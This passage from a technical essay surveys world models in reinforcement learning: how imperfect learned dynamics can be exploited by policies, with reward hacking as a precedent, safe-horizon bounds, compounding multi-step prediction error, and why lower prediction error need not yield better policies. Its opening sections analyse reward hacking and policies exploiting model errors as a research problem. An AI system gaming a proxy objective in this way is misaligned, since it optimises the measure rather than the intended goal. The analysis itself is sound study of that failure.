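The theorem has a precedent for rewards. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward, optimised in place of the true one, *hackable* if some pair of policies ranks one way under the proxy and the other way under the true reward. In their example, the true reward is 1 for each of three rooms that a robot cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. One that counts only the attic is, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. They proved that on any set of policies containing an open set, a proxy is hackable unless it gives the same ranking as the true reward or is indifferent between all policies.

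Their proof does not carry over to world models. A policy's return is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits. The return is linear in the reward because changing the reward function does not affect the visits. Changing the dynamics does affect them, so the return is not linear in the dynamics. This is why the newer proof needs the polynomials. The newer proof gives the result for rewards as a special case.

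Every case of model exploitation can be turned into reward hacking. In an inverted pair, the model ranks π′ above π, but π earns more of the true reward. If we define a new reward for each state and action as how often π′ visits it in the real environment minus how often π does, then π′ beats π under the new reward. In the warehouse, this reward is positive for rolling over the shortcut and negative for using the outer aisle. However, the construction reproduces only one inversion, not the model's ranking of all the other policies.

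The reverse construction fails, for example, when a machine has only two policies, always pressing the left button or always pressing the right one. If the true reward is for left presses and the proxy rewards right presses, the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, so the pair is as hackable as possible. But each policy's return depends only on which button it presses, so no error in the dynamics could change the ranking.

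Rewards and dynamics also differ when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite set, some proxy reward ranks the policies differently from the true reward without rating them all equal or inverting any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from their statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, and shows that no similar guarantee holds for dynamics in general. Its counterexample has three policies, one that earns the full reward in every state, one that earns it in one state out of two, and one that earns nothing anywhere. Every possible model ranks them in the same order, so no model's ranking can differ from the real one, either harmlessly or by inverting a pair. Other finite sets can still be dangerous, as in the warehouse, where two routes are enough for an inversion.

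### A safe horizon

An inversion may be too small to matter. The paper therefore calls a model ε-exploitable only if π beats π′ by more than ε in reality and π′ beats π by more than ε in the model. Adding the two inequalities shows that the gaps of the two policies must sum to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. Any upper limit on the gap below ε therefore rules out such an inversion, and the tight simulation lemma of Lobel and Parr supplies the limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, an exact reward model and a largest one-step error of δ in total variation distance, the longest effective horizon that is guaranteed safe is

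H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For a tolerance of ε = 1, the reward of one perfect step, this reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ, so a horizon ten times longer requires a per-step error roughly a hundred times smaller. An error of 0.01 per step allows an effective horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of about 100 steps needs an error near 0.0001, and Dreamer 4's 333 steps would need about 0.000009.

This severity comes partly from holding the tolerance at 1 while the largest possible return grows with the horizon. If we only need to rule out inversions larger than a tenth of the largest possible return, the same lemma gives H = 1 + 1/(9δ), and the required accuracy rises only in proportion to the horizon.

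| One-step error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the largest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

These horizons can't be any longer without further assumptions, because a variant of Lobel and Parr's two-state example reaches the limit. In the real environment, one action keeps the agent in the rewarding state and the other has a 1% chance of removing it permanently, but the model swaps the two actions. At γ = 0.99, a policy trained in the model picks the risky action and loses half the return, although the model's transition probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point.

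Most models are far from this worst case. The paper compares four pairs of three-state models at γ = 0.9, where the largest return is 10, using policies that choose between two actions with the same probabilities in every state. The pair with a one-step error of 0.81 had a largest inversion of 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. A pair with a smaller error, 0.64, had a larger inversion of 4.35, and a third, with an error of 0.14, had none. The one-step error therefore limits how large an inversion can be but doesn't predict its actual size.

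### From possible to actual exploitation

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions in which the agent sees the full state. It doesn't cover continuous environments, such as a robot arm moving through space, or partially observed ones, such as a room seen through a camera that shows only part of it. The paper leaves both cases to future work.

The open-set condition also excludes any policy network with far fewer weights than the environment has states, because such a network can produce only a thin slice of all possible policies, and that slice contains no open set. The three-state model with an error of 0.14 had no inversion because its policies had one adjustable parameter and both returns rose with it. With one parameter, the gradients of the two returns only need the same sign to avoid inversion. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had 1,088 parameters, so the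 gradients would have to point in exactly the same direction in a 1,088-dimensional space. The usual training of a world model does not enforce this, so inversions are still to be expected even where the theorem does not prove them.

Training follows the gradient of the imagined return, so whether it runs into an inversion depends on the angle between that gradient and the gradient of the real return. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, a small step raises both returns. In the example with x and y, the angle is about 6 degrees. Training would raise x and improve both returns, and the inverted pairs would lie in directions that training does not take. On the shortcut, the gradients are exactly opposite, so every update lowers the robot's real return.

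The relationship between imagined and real return can change during training. Early on, many changes to the policy raise both. Once the policy has made those changes, more of the remaining gains in imagined return come from model errors. Skalse and colleagues describe this pattern in earlier work on faulty rewards, where the true reward rose with the proxy reward, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also caution that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", citing experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

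The definition is symmetric, which also inflates the count of inversions, because it includes pairs in which a policy with a low imagined return would do very well in reality. Skalse and colleagues consider the corresponding case for rewards much less worrying, since a policy that scores badly on the proxy is unlikely to come up during training. They suggest weighting each inversion by the probability that it comes up during training, but nobody can yet calculate that probability for deep reinforcement learning.

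Practical systems can avoid large errors for a while. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and found only small differences over three random seeds with ten test episodes each. It says this is probably because the prediction horizon is short and the agent replans at every step. A small gap is reassuring about the tested policy, but it doesn't rule out that the model ranked a better policy lower.

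In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) accept that exploitation is essentially unavoidable for imperfect models, but argue that in practice it concentrates where data are scarce and the model is uncertain. In a maze experiment, they trained several models on 500 transitions each and used the disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Before any correction, the models predicted 84% to 88% of transitions correctly, depending on the size of the maze. In the maze that the researchers mapped cell by cell, disagreement was high where the predictions were wrong. The experiment measured prediction errors, not the behaviour of a policy trained in the models, so it supports the claim only indirectly. If the claim holds, an agent can use the model's uncertainty to decide which imagined gains to distrust. The warehouse model would be a hard test, because several models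 fitted to dry floor might all predict that the wet tile is dry, so their disagreement would be low despite the error.

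## How one-step and multi-step prediction errors are measured and compared

Testing a world model's predictions requires only recordings of real experience, whereas measuring the gap in return requires a trained policy and new trials in the real environment. Prediction error is therefore usually the first evidence available. But two models can rank in opposite orders on one-step and fifty-step error, and both errors depend on the details of the test.

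### The measurement protocol

To measure prediction error, a tester rolls the model forward from a starting state in a held-out trajectory, feeds it the recorded actions, and measures the distance between the predicted and real states at each step. Averaging over many starting points gives a curve of error against horizon, and its first point is the one-step error. Asadi, Misra and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used every state of an episode as a starting point and computed a separate average for each horizon. They tested their models on each new episode before training on it.

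Lambert and colleagues rescale every variable to run from 0 to 1. They report the median and the 65th and 95th percentiles of the error because a few diverging rollouts can determine the mean.

A model can have a small prediction error and still be useless. Suppose a robot moves 5 cm per step through a 10 m hall, and a model's one-step predictions of its position are off by 6 cm. Divided by the length of the hall, the error is only 0.006, but predicting that the robot stays still gives an even smaller error of 0.005. Dividing the model's error by this no-change error gives 1.2, and any ratio above 1 means that the model predicts worse than assuming nothing changes. The comparison has to be repeated at every horizon, because the real state usually moves further from its starting point over time.

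*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compares LeWorldModel, which predicts compressed image features, with a baseline that predicts no change. In the test task, TwoRoom, a dot moves between two rooms through a door. Three trained versions of the model had one-step errors of 0.116, 0.410 and 0.829 times the baseline error, so the weakest version's error was only 17% lower than the baseline's.

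The same weights can also score very differently depending on their inputs. The version that scored 0.410 scored 5.1 when Singh fed it images without the colour scaling used in training. The best version scored 0.068 when it received all five actions the agent took between frames, but 0.116 when it received one constant action that covered the same distance. Singh's planner can only supply constant actions, so 0.116 is the relevant score for planning.

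The validation loss that Singh logged for the best version was about 300 times too high. One of the network's layers rescales its inputs using stored statistics, which lagged behind as the weights changed during training. Recomputing the statistics cut the loss from 4.60 to 0.0086 without changing any trained weights. Before this fix, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest logged loss meant choosing the one whose statistics happened to be most up to date.

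### How errors compound

With f for the real dynamics and g for the model, as before, the error after one more step is the one-step error at the true state s plus the old error, the difference between s and the prediction ŝ, carried forward through the model:

g(ŝ) − f(s) = [g(s) − f(s)] + [g(ŝ) − g(s)]

In the simplest case the state is a single number, every step adds the same error b, and the model multiplies the old error by a constant ρ:

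eₖ₊₁ = ρeₖ + b, which gives eₖ = b(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵏ⁻¹)

| Steps ahead | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | b | b |
| 15 | 7.9b | 15b | 32b |
| 50 | 10b | 50b | 1,164b |
| 200 | 10b | 200b | 1.9 billion b |

The one-step error is b in all three columns. With ρ = 0.9, old errors fade, so only the last few dozen steps contribute much and the total never exceeds 10b. A warm room cooling towards the outside temperature behaves like this, because an error in the starting temperature matters less over time. With ρ = 1, errors add up, as they do when a robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns. A pole balanced on its end has ρ above 1, because a small tilt grows.

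The table assumes that every error points in the same direction. Random, independent errors with a typical size of b partly cancel, so the typical total after 50 steps is 2.3b at ρ = 0.9, 7.1b at ρ = 1 and 256b at ρ = 1.1. Cancellation slows the growth but does not stop it when ρ is above 1.

The brackets can also be arranged differently:

g(ŝ) − f(s) = [g(ŝ) − f(ŝ)] + [f(ŝ) − f(s)]

Now the real dynamics stretch the old error, and the new error is the model's mistake at the predicted state ŝ instead of the true one. The two versions describe the same total, but this one shows how distribution shift enters. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) points out that ŝ may be a "fake" input, a state that cannot occur in the environment. If a model was trained only on real states, its new errors on such inputs can be much larger than the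 one-step error measured on recordings. In that case b grows along the rollout.

Prediction error also stops growing at some point in most environments, because the range of possible states is limited. A pole that has fallen, for example, cannot fall further. If a model's predictions still look plausible but are no longer related to the real state, the predicted and real states are like two independent draws from the same distribution, and their mean squared difference is twice the variance. Always predicting the average state gives half that error. Over long horizons, such a model therefore scores worse than a constant prediction, although the constant is useless for choosing actions.

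### The base study

Lambert and colleagues tested these shapes on simulated systems whose growth factor they could choose. Each system had three state variables and three equal poles, which are the counterpart of ρ for several variables. The researchers trained neural networks on 100 trajectories to predict one step ahead, rolled the networks forward, and measured their error on 100 other trajectories.

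In stable systems, the error rose over a short initial horizon and then levelled off. It got much worse as the poles approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot. Among very stable systems, with poles below 0.25, the exact value made little difference. The common view that errors always multiply is therefore wrong for stable systems. But in most of the cases tested, the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control.

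Lambert and colleagues found that random disturbances raised the level of the error but did not make it grow faster from step to step. However, in their standard set-up, the effect of an action on the state changed at random from one trajectory to the next, which no single model could learn. When they removed the influence of the actions, the error fell about a hundredfold. The random variation in the actions' effects had therefore masked the much smaller disturbances they added, so their limited effect is weak evidence about noise in general. Noise did matter at high levels, where raising it from ten to fifteen times the standard amount made the error about fifteen times larger.

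Increasing the number of variables from 3 to 81 did not make errors grow faster as long as the researchers limited how strongly the variables amplified one another. Without that limit, larger systems were effectively less stable and their errors grew rapidly.

The tests were repeated on three simulated robots. Cartpole has to balance a pole on a cart, Quadrotor has to hold a drone steady, and Reacher has to move an arm to a target. The two balancing tasks had similar error curves, which differed from Reacher's. Model type affected accuracy on each robot, but no type was best on all three, and the ensembles that many methods rely on were not consistently more accurate. On Reacher, changing the state representation helped more reliably than changing the model type. An angle jumps from 2π back to 0 when a joint completes a turn. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine avoids this jump.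 It made the state larger but notably cut the error over the first 50 steps.

The paper also includes recordings from two real robots, a 27-gram drone and a four-legged walker. For the drone, models trained on data with a lower control frequency were more accurate over the same number of steps, even though those steps covered more time. The drone barely moves between two readings taken very close together, so sensor noise makes up much of the difference between them. Comparing models by error per step is therefore misleading if their steps last different lengths of time.

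The most direct evidence for the study's main conclusion, that a system's dynamics determine the shape of the error curve, comes from the systems whose poles the researchers set. The evidence from the robots is less direct because the researchers could not compute the robots' poles, and the tasks differ in many other ways. The models were also small networks that predicted low-dimensional states, so the study does not show how errors grow in a world model that predicts images.

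### Why the two errors rank models differently

Two models of the same environment can have different error growth factors, because accumulated error passes through each model's own equations. Suppose model A adds an error of 0.01 per step and multiplies its accumulated error by 1.05, while model B adds 0.03 and multiplies by 0.9. Model A's one-step error is a third of model B's, but its accumulated error is larger from step 17 onward. By step 50, model A's error is 2.1 and model B's is 0.30.

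Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, found such reversals when they compared three learned models of simulated robots. ADM, in its published form, learns from predictions of up to three steps. MoSim has rigid-body physics built in. Their own model, DPWM, learns to predict the state any number of steps ahead, up to 100, in a single calculation. The table gives the squared errors for a one-legged hopping robot controlled by a trained policy, with short bursts of random actions mixed in.

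| Steps ahead | DPWM | ADM | MoSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 5.42 | 0.563 |
| 100 | 0.273 | 14.9 | 30.3 |
| 200 | 2.72 | 15.4 | no finite prediction |

ADM has the lowest error of the three at one step and the highest at 16, where its error is 43 times that of DPWM. MoSim is less accurate than ADM by 100 steps, and its rollout is numerically unstable by 200. DPWM's error rises tenfold between 100 and 200 steps, beyond the horizons it trained on. On a running robot under random actions, DPWM has the lower error up to 100 steps, but MoSim has the lower error at 200 (0.32 versus 0.51). These errors are in raw physical units, so they can be compared between models but not between robots.

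Training on one-step error contributes to such reversals. The one-step loss weights every transition equally, but transitions contribute unequally to the error after 50 steps. By then, a mistake made at the first step has been multiplied by ρ⁴⁹, which is 0.006 at ρ = 0.9 and 107 at ρ = 1.1. Early transitions therefore matter most in an unstable system and late ones in a stable system. A model can reduce its average one-step error by improving on transitions that hardly affect the final state.

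Long rollouts can also improve while the one-step error stays the same. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) studied models of environments represented as graphs of connected parts, such as agents, tools and routes. They limited how strongly the model amplifies errors, trained it to stay consistent over whole rollouts, and gave more weight to the most critical parts of the graph. Long rollouts became more stable with no loss of one-step accuracy, so measuring only one-step error would not have shown the improvement.

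Lower long-horizon error does not by itself show that a model will produce a better policy. In Singh's experiments, one-step error did not predict which version would plan best over long distances.

### Three ways to learn long predictions

The standard approach is to train a model to predict one step ahead, then feed each prediction back in as input for the next step. The model takes little compute to train and can predict at any horizon, but it never received its own outputs as inputs during training.

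Another approach keeps the one-step model but trains it on a multi-step loss. The model predicts a chain of steps from its own outputs, and the loss penalises the errors along the chain. This weights each transition by its contribution to the final error. However, gradients have to pass back through every step, which takes more memory as the chain gets longer and can make the gradients vanish or explode.

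A direct multi-step model never uses its own predictions as input. The version by Asadi and colleagues has a separate function for each horizon h, which takes the starting state and the next h actions and outputs the state h steps later. To simulate a policy, the agent predicts the state one step ahead, lets the policy choose the next action there, and then predicts the state two steps ahead from the original starting state and both actions. The agent uses the intermediate predictions only to choose actions, so their errors never enter the model as input states, but they can still lead the policy to choose a different action.

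Asadi and colleagues derived bounds on the error in the total reward over H steps. For a one-step model, the error at step h enters the bound H−h times, because it affects all the later states. With H = 8, the seven errors enter 28 times in total. For a direct model, which predicts h steps ahead in one go, each h-step error enters the bound once, for a total of seven. The direct model has the smaller bound only if its error grows slowly with h, since predicting further ahead is harder. Asadi and colleagues argue that it does grow slowly under weak assumptions about the network. In three simple control tasks, the direct model was more accurate at longer horizons.

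Their 2018 paper shows the difference most clearly in the Atari game Breakout, where a paddle has to keep a ball in play. The one-step model predicted frames well for about three steps, then deteriorated quickly. Ten steps ahead, it failed to place the ball correctly in every test example. The direct model placed the paddle accurately and the ball some of the time. They call the result preliminary, and it rests on 100 recorded episodes.

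Neither study establishes when a direct model is worth the extra difficulty of learning it. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Imperfect Models*, answered this for linear systems by comparing a direct model with a one-step model rolled forward. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, added proofs for the one-step model trained on a multi-step loss. The answer depends on whether the model receives the full state.

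If the model class contains the true dynamics, the ordinary one-step model has the lowest error once there is plenty of data, followed by the one trained on a multi-step loss and then the direct model. All three errors shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of data, but the direct model has far more parameters to estimate. For a system with two state variables and one action, a linear one-step model has 6 parameters and a direct model for a five-step horizon has 70. The direct model's targets are also noisier, because they include the random disturbances of all the steps in between.

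The extra data a direct multi-step model needs to match the accuracy of a one-step model depends on how stable the system is. For a single variable that is multiplied by ρ < 1 and receives some noise at each step, the formulas of Somalwar and colleagues give a two-step excess error proportional to 4ρ² for the one-step model and to 1 + 3ρ² for the direct model. The direct model therefore needs 75% more data when ρ = 0.5, but only 6% more when ρ = 0.9.

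If the model receives only part of the state, the ranking of the methods reverses, and more data does not change this. In one of the paper's examples, two variables each tend to shrink by 10% per step, and the first also receives the value of the second. A noisy sensor reads only the first variable. The hidden variable keeps the readings high from one step to the next, so the best one-step prediction is 0.989 times the current reading. Repeating that rule for 20 steps gives 0.80 times the current reading, whereas the best 20-step prediction is 0.37 times. A direct model avoids this error by fitting a separate rule for each horizon. A model trained with a multi-step loss falls in between because it must use one rule that works tolerably at all horizons.

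Somalwar and colleagues found the same two orders in a small nonlinear system, averaging over 200 datasets at horizons from 5 to 25 steps. Their proofs hold only for linear systems.

The results of Li and colleagues seem to contradict this theory. Their robots' observations contained the full physical state and the simulator had no random disturbances, yet the direct model beat both rivals at most horizons. The likely reason is that the theory also assumes a model that can represent the true dynamics exactly. A neural network cannot exactly represent a foot striking the ground, so some error remains and compounds as the model is rolled forward. MoSim, with its built-in physics, comes closer to meeting this assumption, and on the hopping robot under random actions it beat DPWM at 1 and 16 steps and roughly tied with it at 100. DPWM differed from its rivals in training horizon as well as structure.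 When Li and colleagues retrained ADM on horizons of up to 100 steps, it improved substantially, so they attribute most of the gain to the training objective.

Besides changes to how the model learns, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points to planning at several time scales as a way to limit compounding error, because it regularly ties long predictions back to real observations. The paper concludes that no measure tried so far eliminates the problem. Its goal is a model whose errors stay bounded over the horizons that planning needs, not just one with a lower one-step loss.

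### What averages hide

An error curve averages over states and over the components of each state, so a model can have a low average error and still mispredict the one detail that determines success at the task.

Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, tested whether a DreamerV3 model of a simulated two-legged walker captured the effects of ground friction. They varied the friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. The walker's policy, trained at normal friction, earned about 650 points in the real simulator at half the normal friction but only about 200 at a tenth, because its gait broke down. If the model had captured the physics, its imagined rollouts should have changed as well.

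The researchers compared imagined and real rollouts indirectly, by measuring how far the walker's height at each step departed from the value constant velocity would predict. In real walking, the largest departures come when a foot hits the ground. The model received the first five observations of a rollout on the altered ground and imagined the rest, up to 64 steps (1.6 seconds). In the real simulator, the average departure rose by about 2% for every 10% drop in friction. In imagination it showed no detectable trend, either for this model or for two others trained from different random starts. Adding noise to the observed joint angles did change the imagined motion, so the missing trend was not a fault of the measure.

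One explanation is that a model trained at a single friction value has no data from any other. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained a further model on episodes with friction drawn at random from the whole range. Its imagined rollouts did not respond to friction either, although the difference between the real and imagined trends was too small to be statistically reliable in this comparison. Five observations also cover only an eighth of a second, less than one cycle of the gait, and may contain too little evidence of how slippery the ground is.

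The measurements do not fully support the paper's title. A model that only extended the current motion would show almost no departure from constant velocity, but the imagined rollouts departed from it about 30 times as much as the real ones over 64 steps. The experiment does show, for one flat, two-dimensional walker, that the imagined rollouts did not reflect a change in friction that ruined the real gait. An error curve measured at normal friction could not have shown this.

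Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained a world model on 96,000 frames of expert driving in the CARLA simulator. Like Dreamer, the model computes its latent state from its memory and a camera image when one is available, but has to predict the state without an image during imagination. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell from the latent state whether there was an obstacle ahead. To track this information through imagination, they applied the same classifier to imagined states up to 15 steps into the future.

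The classifier's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen obstacle scene higher than a randomly chosen clear one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. On 100 scenes of each kind, the AUC was 0.85 for states computed with the camera image. It fell to 0.79 after one imagined step and then steadily to 0.71 after 15. Almost half of the loss therefore came from a one-step error in a single feature, rather than from small errors compounding over many steps. This error would barely change the average error over the whole image, because a distant obstacle covers only a few of the 4,096 pixels in each frame.

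The model also had an ensemble of five predictors, whose disagreement was meant to signal uncertainty. This disagreement distinguished obstacle scenes from clear ones with an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15, about the same as guessing. The predictors had all been trained on the same driving data, and their predictions agreed as the obstacle faded from the predicted state.

The classifier had trained only on states computed from camera images, so part of the decline in AUC may reflect its unfamiliarity with imagined states. A fixed mismatch would have lowered the AUC only at the first step, but the AUC kept falling. However, a mismatch that grows with each step would produce the same pattern as a loss of information. Kwon and colleagues say that a classifier trained on imagined states would distinguish the two, but they lacked the labels to train one. They also trained only one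 model, with one random seed, and describe the work as a case study.

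## Whether lower prediction error gives a better policy

Engineers train a world model to predict, but they judge it by the behaviour it produces. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem *objective mismatch*. The usual procedure solves two separate optimisation problems, one after the other:

- model: maximise the sum of log p(s′ | s, a) over the recorded transitions
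- controller: maximise the expected sum of rewards over the planned steps

The model's training loss does not include the reward, so it does not reflect which predictions the policy's behaviour will depend on. If prediction error and reward still improved together, an engineer could improve a policy by improving the predictions, and choose between models by comparing their errors on held-out recordings.

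### Likelihood and reward

Lambert and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged robot run. Their models, 1,000 for the first task and 2,400 for the second, came from an algorithm that plans with a learned model instead of training a policy. They ran the planner ten times with each model and compared the average reward with the model's log-likelihood on three datasets, a measure of its one-step accuracy.

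Models that assigned a higher likelihood to transitions from expert runs tended to lead to more reward, though with many exceptions. The trend was weaker on data that the algorithm had collected while learning, and there was no clear trend on transitions sampled from the whole state space. Accuracy on expert runs probably mattered more because those runs pass through the states that a good controller visits. However, an engineer who already has expert runs to test on has less need for the model.

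They also tracked 50 pole-balancing models of each type during training and ran the planner after every pass through the data. With networks that predict probabilities, the reward peaked and later fell, while the validation loss was still slowly improving at the 500th pass. Choosing the model with the lowest loss would therefore have given a worse controller than choosing the one with the highest reward.

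Finally, Lambert and colleagues searched for small changes to the last layer of one of their own models, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Two models that look equally accurate can therefore behave very differently. Because the search was designed to find such a case, the result does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

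In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) found 46 papers that proposed solutions to objective mismatch. They describe the relationship between model accuracy and return as highly nuanced, and cite some work which found that further gains in accuracy improve the policy less and less. There is also a theoretical argument on the other side, that one-step transitions contain all the information the model and the policy need. However, it assumes a policy that fully accounts for its uncertainty about the model, which is generally intractable to compute.

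### Better long-range predictions, similar returns

One-step accuracy may be the wrong kind of accuracy. In *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error*, Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) trained one-step models on a weighted sum of the errors at 1 to h steps ahead. They tried h = 2, 3, 4 and 10 on eight datasets from three simulated tasks, adding noise of up to 5% of each variable's range to the observations. They scored predictions by R², averaged over horizons of 1 to 50 steps. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average state.

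With noise, the new loss clearly improved this score on seven of the eight datasets, and on most of them the benefit grew with the noise. The best weights fell quickly for steps further ahead. A longer account, *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), reports that for h = 10 the best weight for each step was roughly half that of the step before. That puts about 94% of the weight on the first four steps, so the ten-step loss was in effect a much shorter one.

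They then trained policies on one of the datasets, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright. Without noise, the baseline trained on one-step error earned a return of nearly 700. The models with h = 2 and h = 4 did slightly better, and the one with h = 10 did not. With 1% noise, every agent did much worse, and the models chosen for long-range accuracy did not improve on the baseline, even though the new loss had helped prediction most when there was noise.

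Benechehab and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: objective mismatch, the difficulty of training through a chain of predictions, and the difficulty of searching for good weights. Their agent also practised on short rollouts, so accuracy 50 steps ahead may have had little effect on what it learned. They measured returns on only one dataset, so the result is better evidence that prediction error can fall without returns rising than that this usually happens.

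### Choosing a checkpoint without running it

During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and must choose which to use. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, studied this choice in LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft must land softly on a pad. They fitted a Dreamer-style world model to 872 games played by people and saved 100 checkpoints. They tested each one in 20 real games, using a planner that looked 25 steps ahead in the model.

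In their main run, the planner's smoothed return peaked at +153 around the 310th pass through the data and collapsed after the 380th, while the validation loss kept improving throughout. Returns collapsed in five of eight runs that differed only in their random seed. One seed ended at −32 when trained on one type of graphics card and at +158 on another. Among five runs compared directly, the one with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best return. Multi-step error was no better as a warning, since the error in the total reward predicted over a recorded sequence of actions kept falling in 10 of 12 further runs, and the two exceptions had never landed well.

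Earlier versions of the paper proposed a remedy called the *reward observability fraction*. The model's latent state consists of 272 numbers. Some directions in that space affect the next 25 predicted observations, so real observations can reveal errors along them but not along the others. The fraction measures how much of the reward prediction's sensitivity lies in the directions that affect these observations. On the original run it had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the return, and the paper recommended using it and a composite score built on it to choose checkpoints without playing any games.

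Smolyanskiy and Shock have since withdrawn that recommendation. In other runs the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79, and rescaling the latent numbers changes the fraction without changing the model's predictions. They then screened 108 candidate indicators (four summaries of each of 27 measurements) on 17 training runs. None passed a test that allowed for the number of candidates. The best had a correlation of 0.82, which fell to between −0.17 and −0.09 on 12 new runs. With only 17 runs, a candidate needed a correlation of at least 0.76 to pass, so the screen could have missed a moderately useful indicator.

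The model underestimates the penalty for a crash, a rare event that decides the game, and this may explain why the planner relies on the smaller rewards along the way. A crash loses 100 points. The model predicted about −80 when it had observed the crash, but only −7 to −10 when it had to imagine the crash in advance. This was true of both healthy and collapsing runs, so it does not explain why some runs collapse.

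A good checkpoint could still train a good policy. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained one entirely in imagined 15-step rollouts, and it averaged +189.5 over 100 fresh games. The best policy trained in the real game averaged +183.7 and needed 65 times as much real training data. The difference in return is well within the noise, and the imagination-trained policy crashed badly more often (5 games against 1). Both policies had scored higher on the games used to select them, by 28 points for the imagination-trained policy and 9 for the other, which is another example of the optimiser's curse.

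The 65-fold saving counts only training data. To find the good stretch of checkpoints, the researchers had to play 2,000 real games with the planner, more than twice the number in the dataset. They conclude that running a small number of real trials is the practical way to choose a checkpoint.

### Errors at the states a planner reaches

A world model can become worse for planning even as it gets better at predicting recordings. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts its explanation with how a planner works. The planner rolls out many candidate action sequences in the model and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. These sequences can lead to states that appear in no recording, where the model must extrapolate.

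Lobel and Parr prove a bound for policies, and You et al. prove the same kind of bound for plans. The loss from planning in the model is at most the model's overestimate of the best plan's cost plus its underestimate of the chosen plan's cost, so it is never more than twice the largest error on any candidate plan. The average error on the recordings does not appear in this bound.

The model's average error on the recordings limits its error on the states the planner visits, as long as those states were recorded. If the planner visits no state more than ten times as often as the recordings do, the mean squared error on its states is at most ten times the average on the recordings. Once the planner reaches a state with no recordings, such as the warehouse robot's wet tile, there is no limit, and a model with zero error on the data can be arbitrarily wrong there.

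You and colleagues regard underestimated costs as the harmful errors, because the planner favours actions that look less costly than they are. Their bound also includes overestimated costs, which the warehouse model produces when it still predicts a slippery tile after staff have dried it.

A constructed example compares two systems with almost the same error on the data, 0.63 and 0.64. In one, actions kept the state within the region covered by the data, and planning lost nothing. In the other, actions took the state outside that region, and planning lost 11.9.

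There is less evidence from trained models. You et al. trained world models for two tasks, steering a dot between rooms and pushing a block, with two training losses and three random seeds each. On the pushing task, three models with validation losses within about 8% of one another succeeded in 78%, 84% and 92% of attempts. Over all the runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024, while a score for accuracy on the states the planner reached had a correlation of 0.62 with success. With about a dozen runs, the true correlation between validation loss and success could still be moderately positive or negative.

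Computing the better score requires comparing predicted rollouts with what happens when the agent carries out its plans, so recordings alone are not enough. You et al. also report that choosing models by this score worked no better than choosing them by their success rate.

### Which errors cost return

Most errors may be harmless, even in the states that a policy visits. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, a technical report from May 2026, Li, Lee and colleagues present a way to find the harmful ones. In their main example, an agent playing the video game Pong scores 21, the maximum, in what they call the world model, and 15 in the "real" game, where the screen goes black at 15 randomly chosen steps. Only two of those blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, made the agent lose points. The first did not visibly lead to a lost point until about step 600.

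The method replays the game using the model's version of some steps and the real version of others, and records how the final score changes. Each step receives a Shapley value, which is its average effect on the score over the possible combinations of the other steps. Computing this for every step separately would take too many replays, so Li and colleagues start with long blocks of steps, discard the blocks that make no difference and keep halving the rest. Eleven rounds are enough for a game of under 2,000 steps. In a 3,000-step game the method needed 156 replays, while a version without the halving failed to find the cause within 5,000 replays.

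Averaging prediction error over frames would have counted all 15 blackouts equally. It can also miss an error entirely. In another test, the agent sometimes lost 10 points for collecting a coin instead of gaining them, while every image stayed the same.

Both worlds in these experiments are versions of an ordinary simulator, and the researchers added the errors themselves. The method assumes that the harmful steps are few and that their effects do not cancel. A learned model is usually slightly wrong everywhere, so its harmful errors may be spread over more steps. The replays also require an environment that can restart from any recorded moment, which is possible in a game but not in a warehouse.

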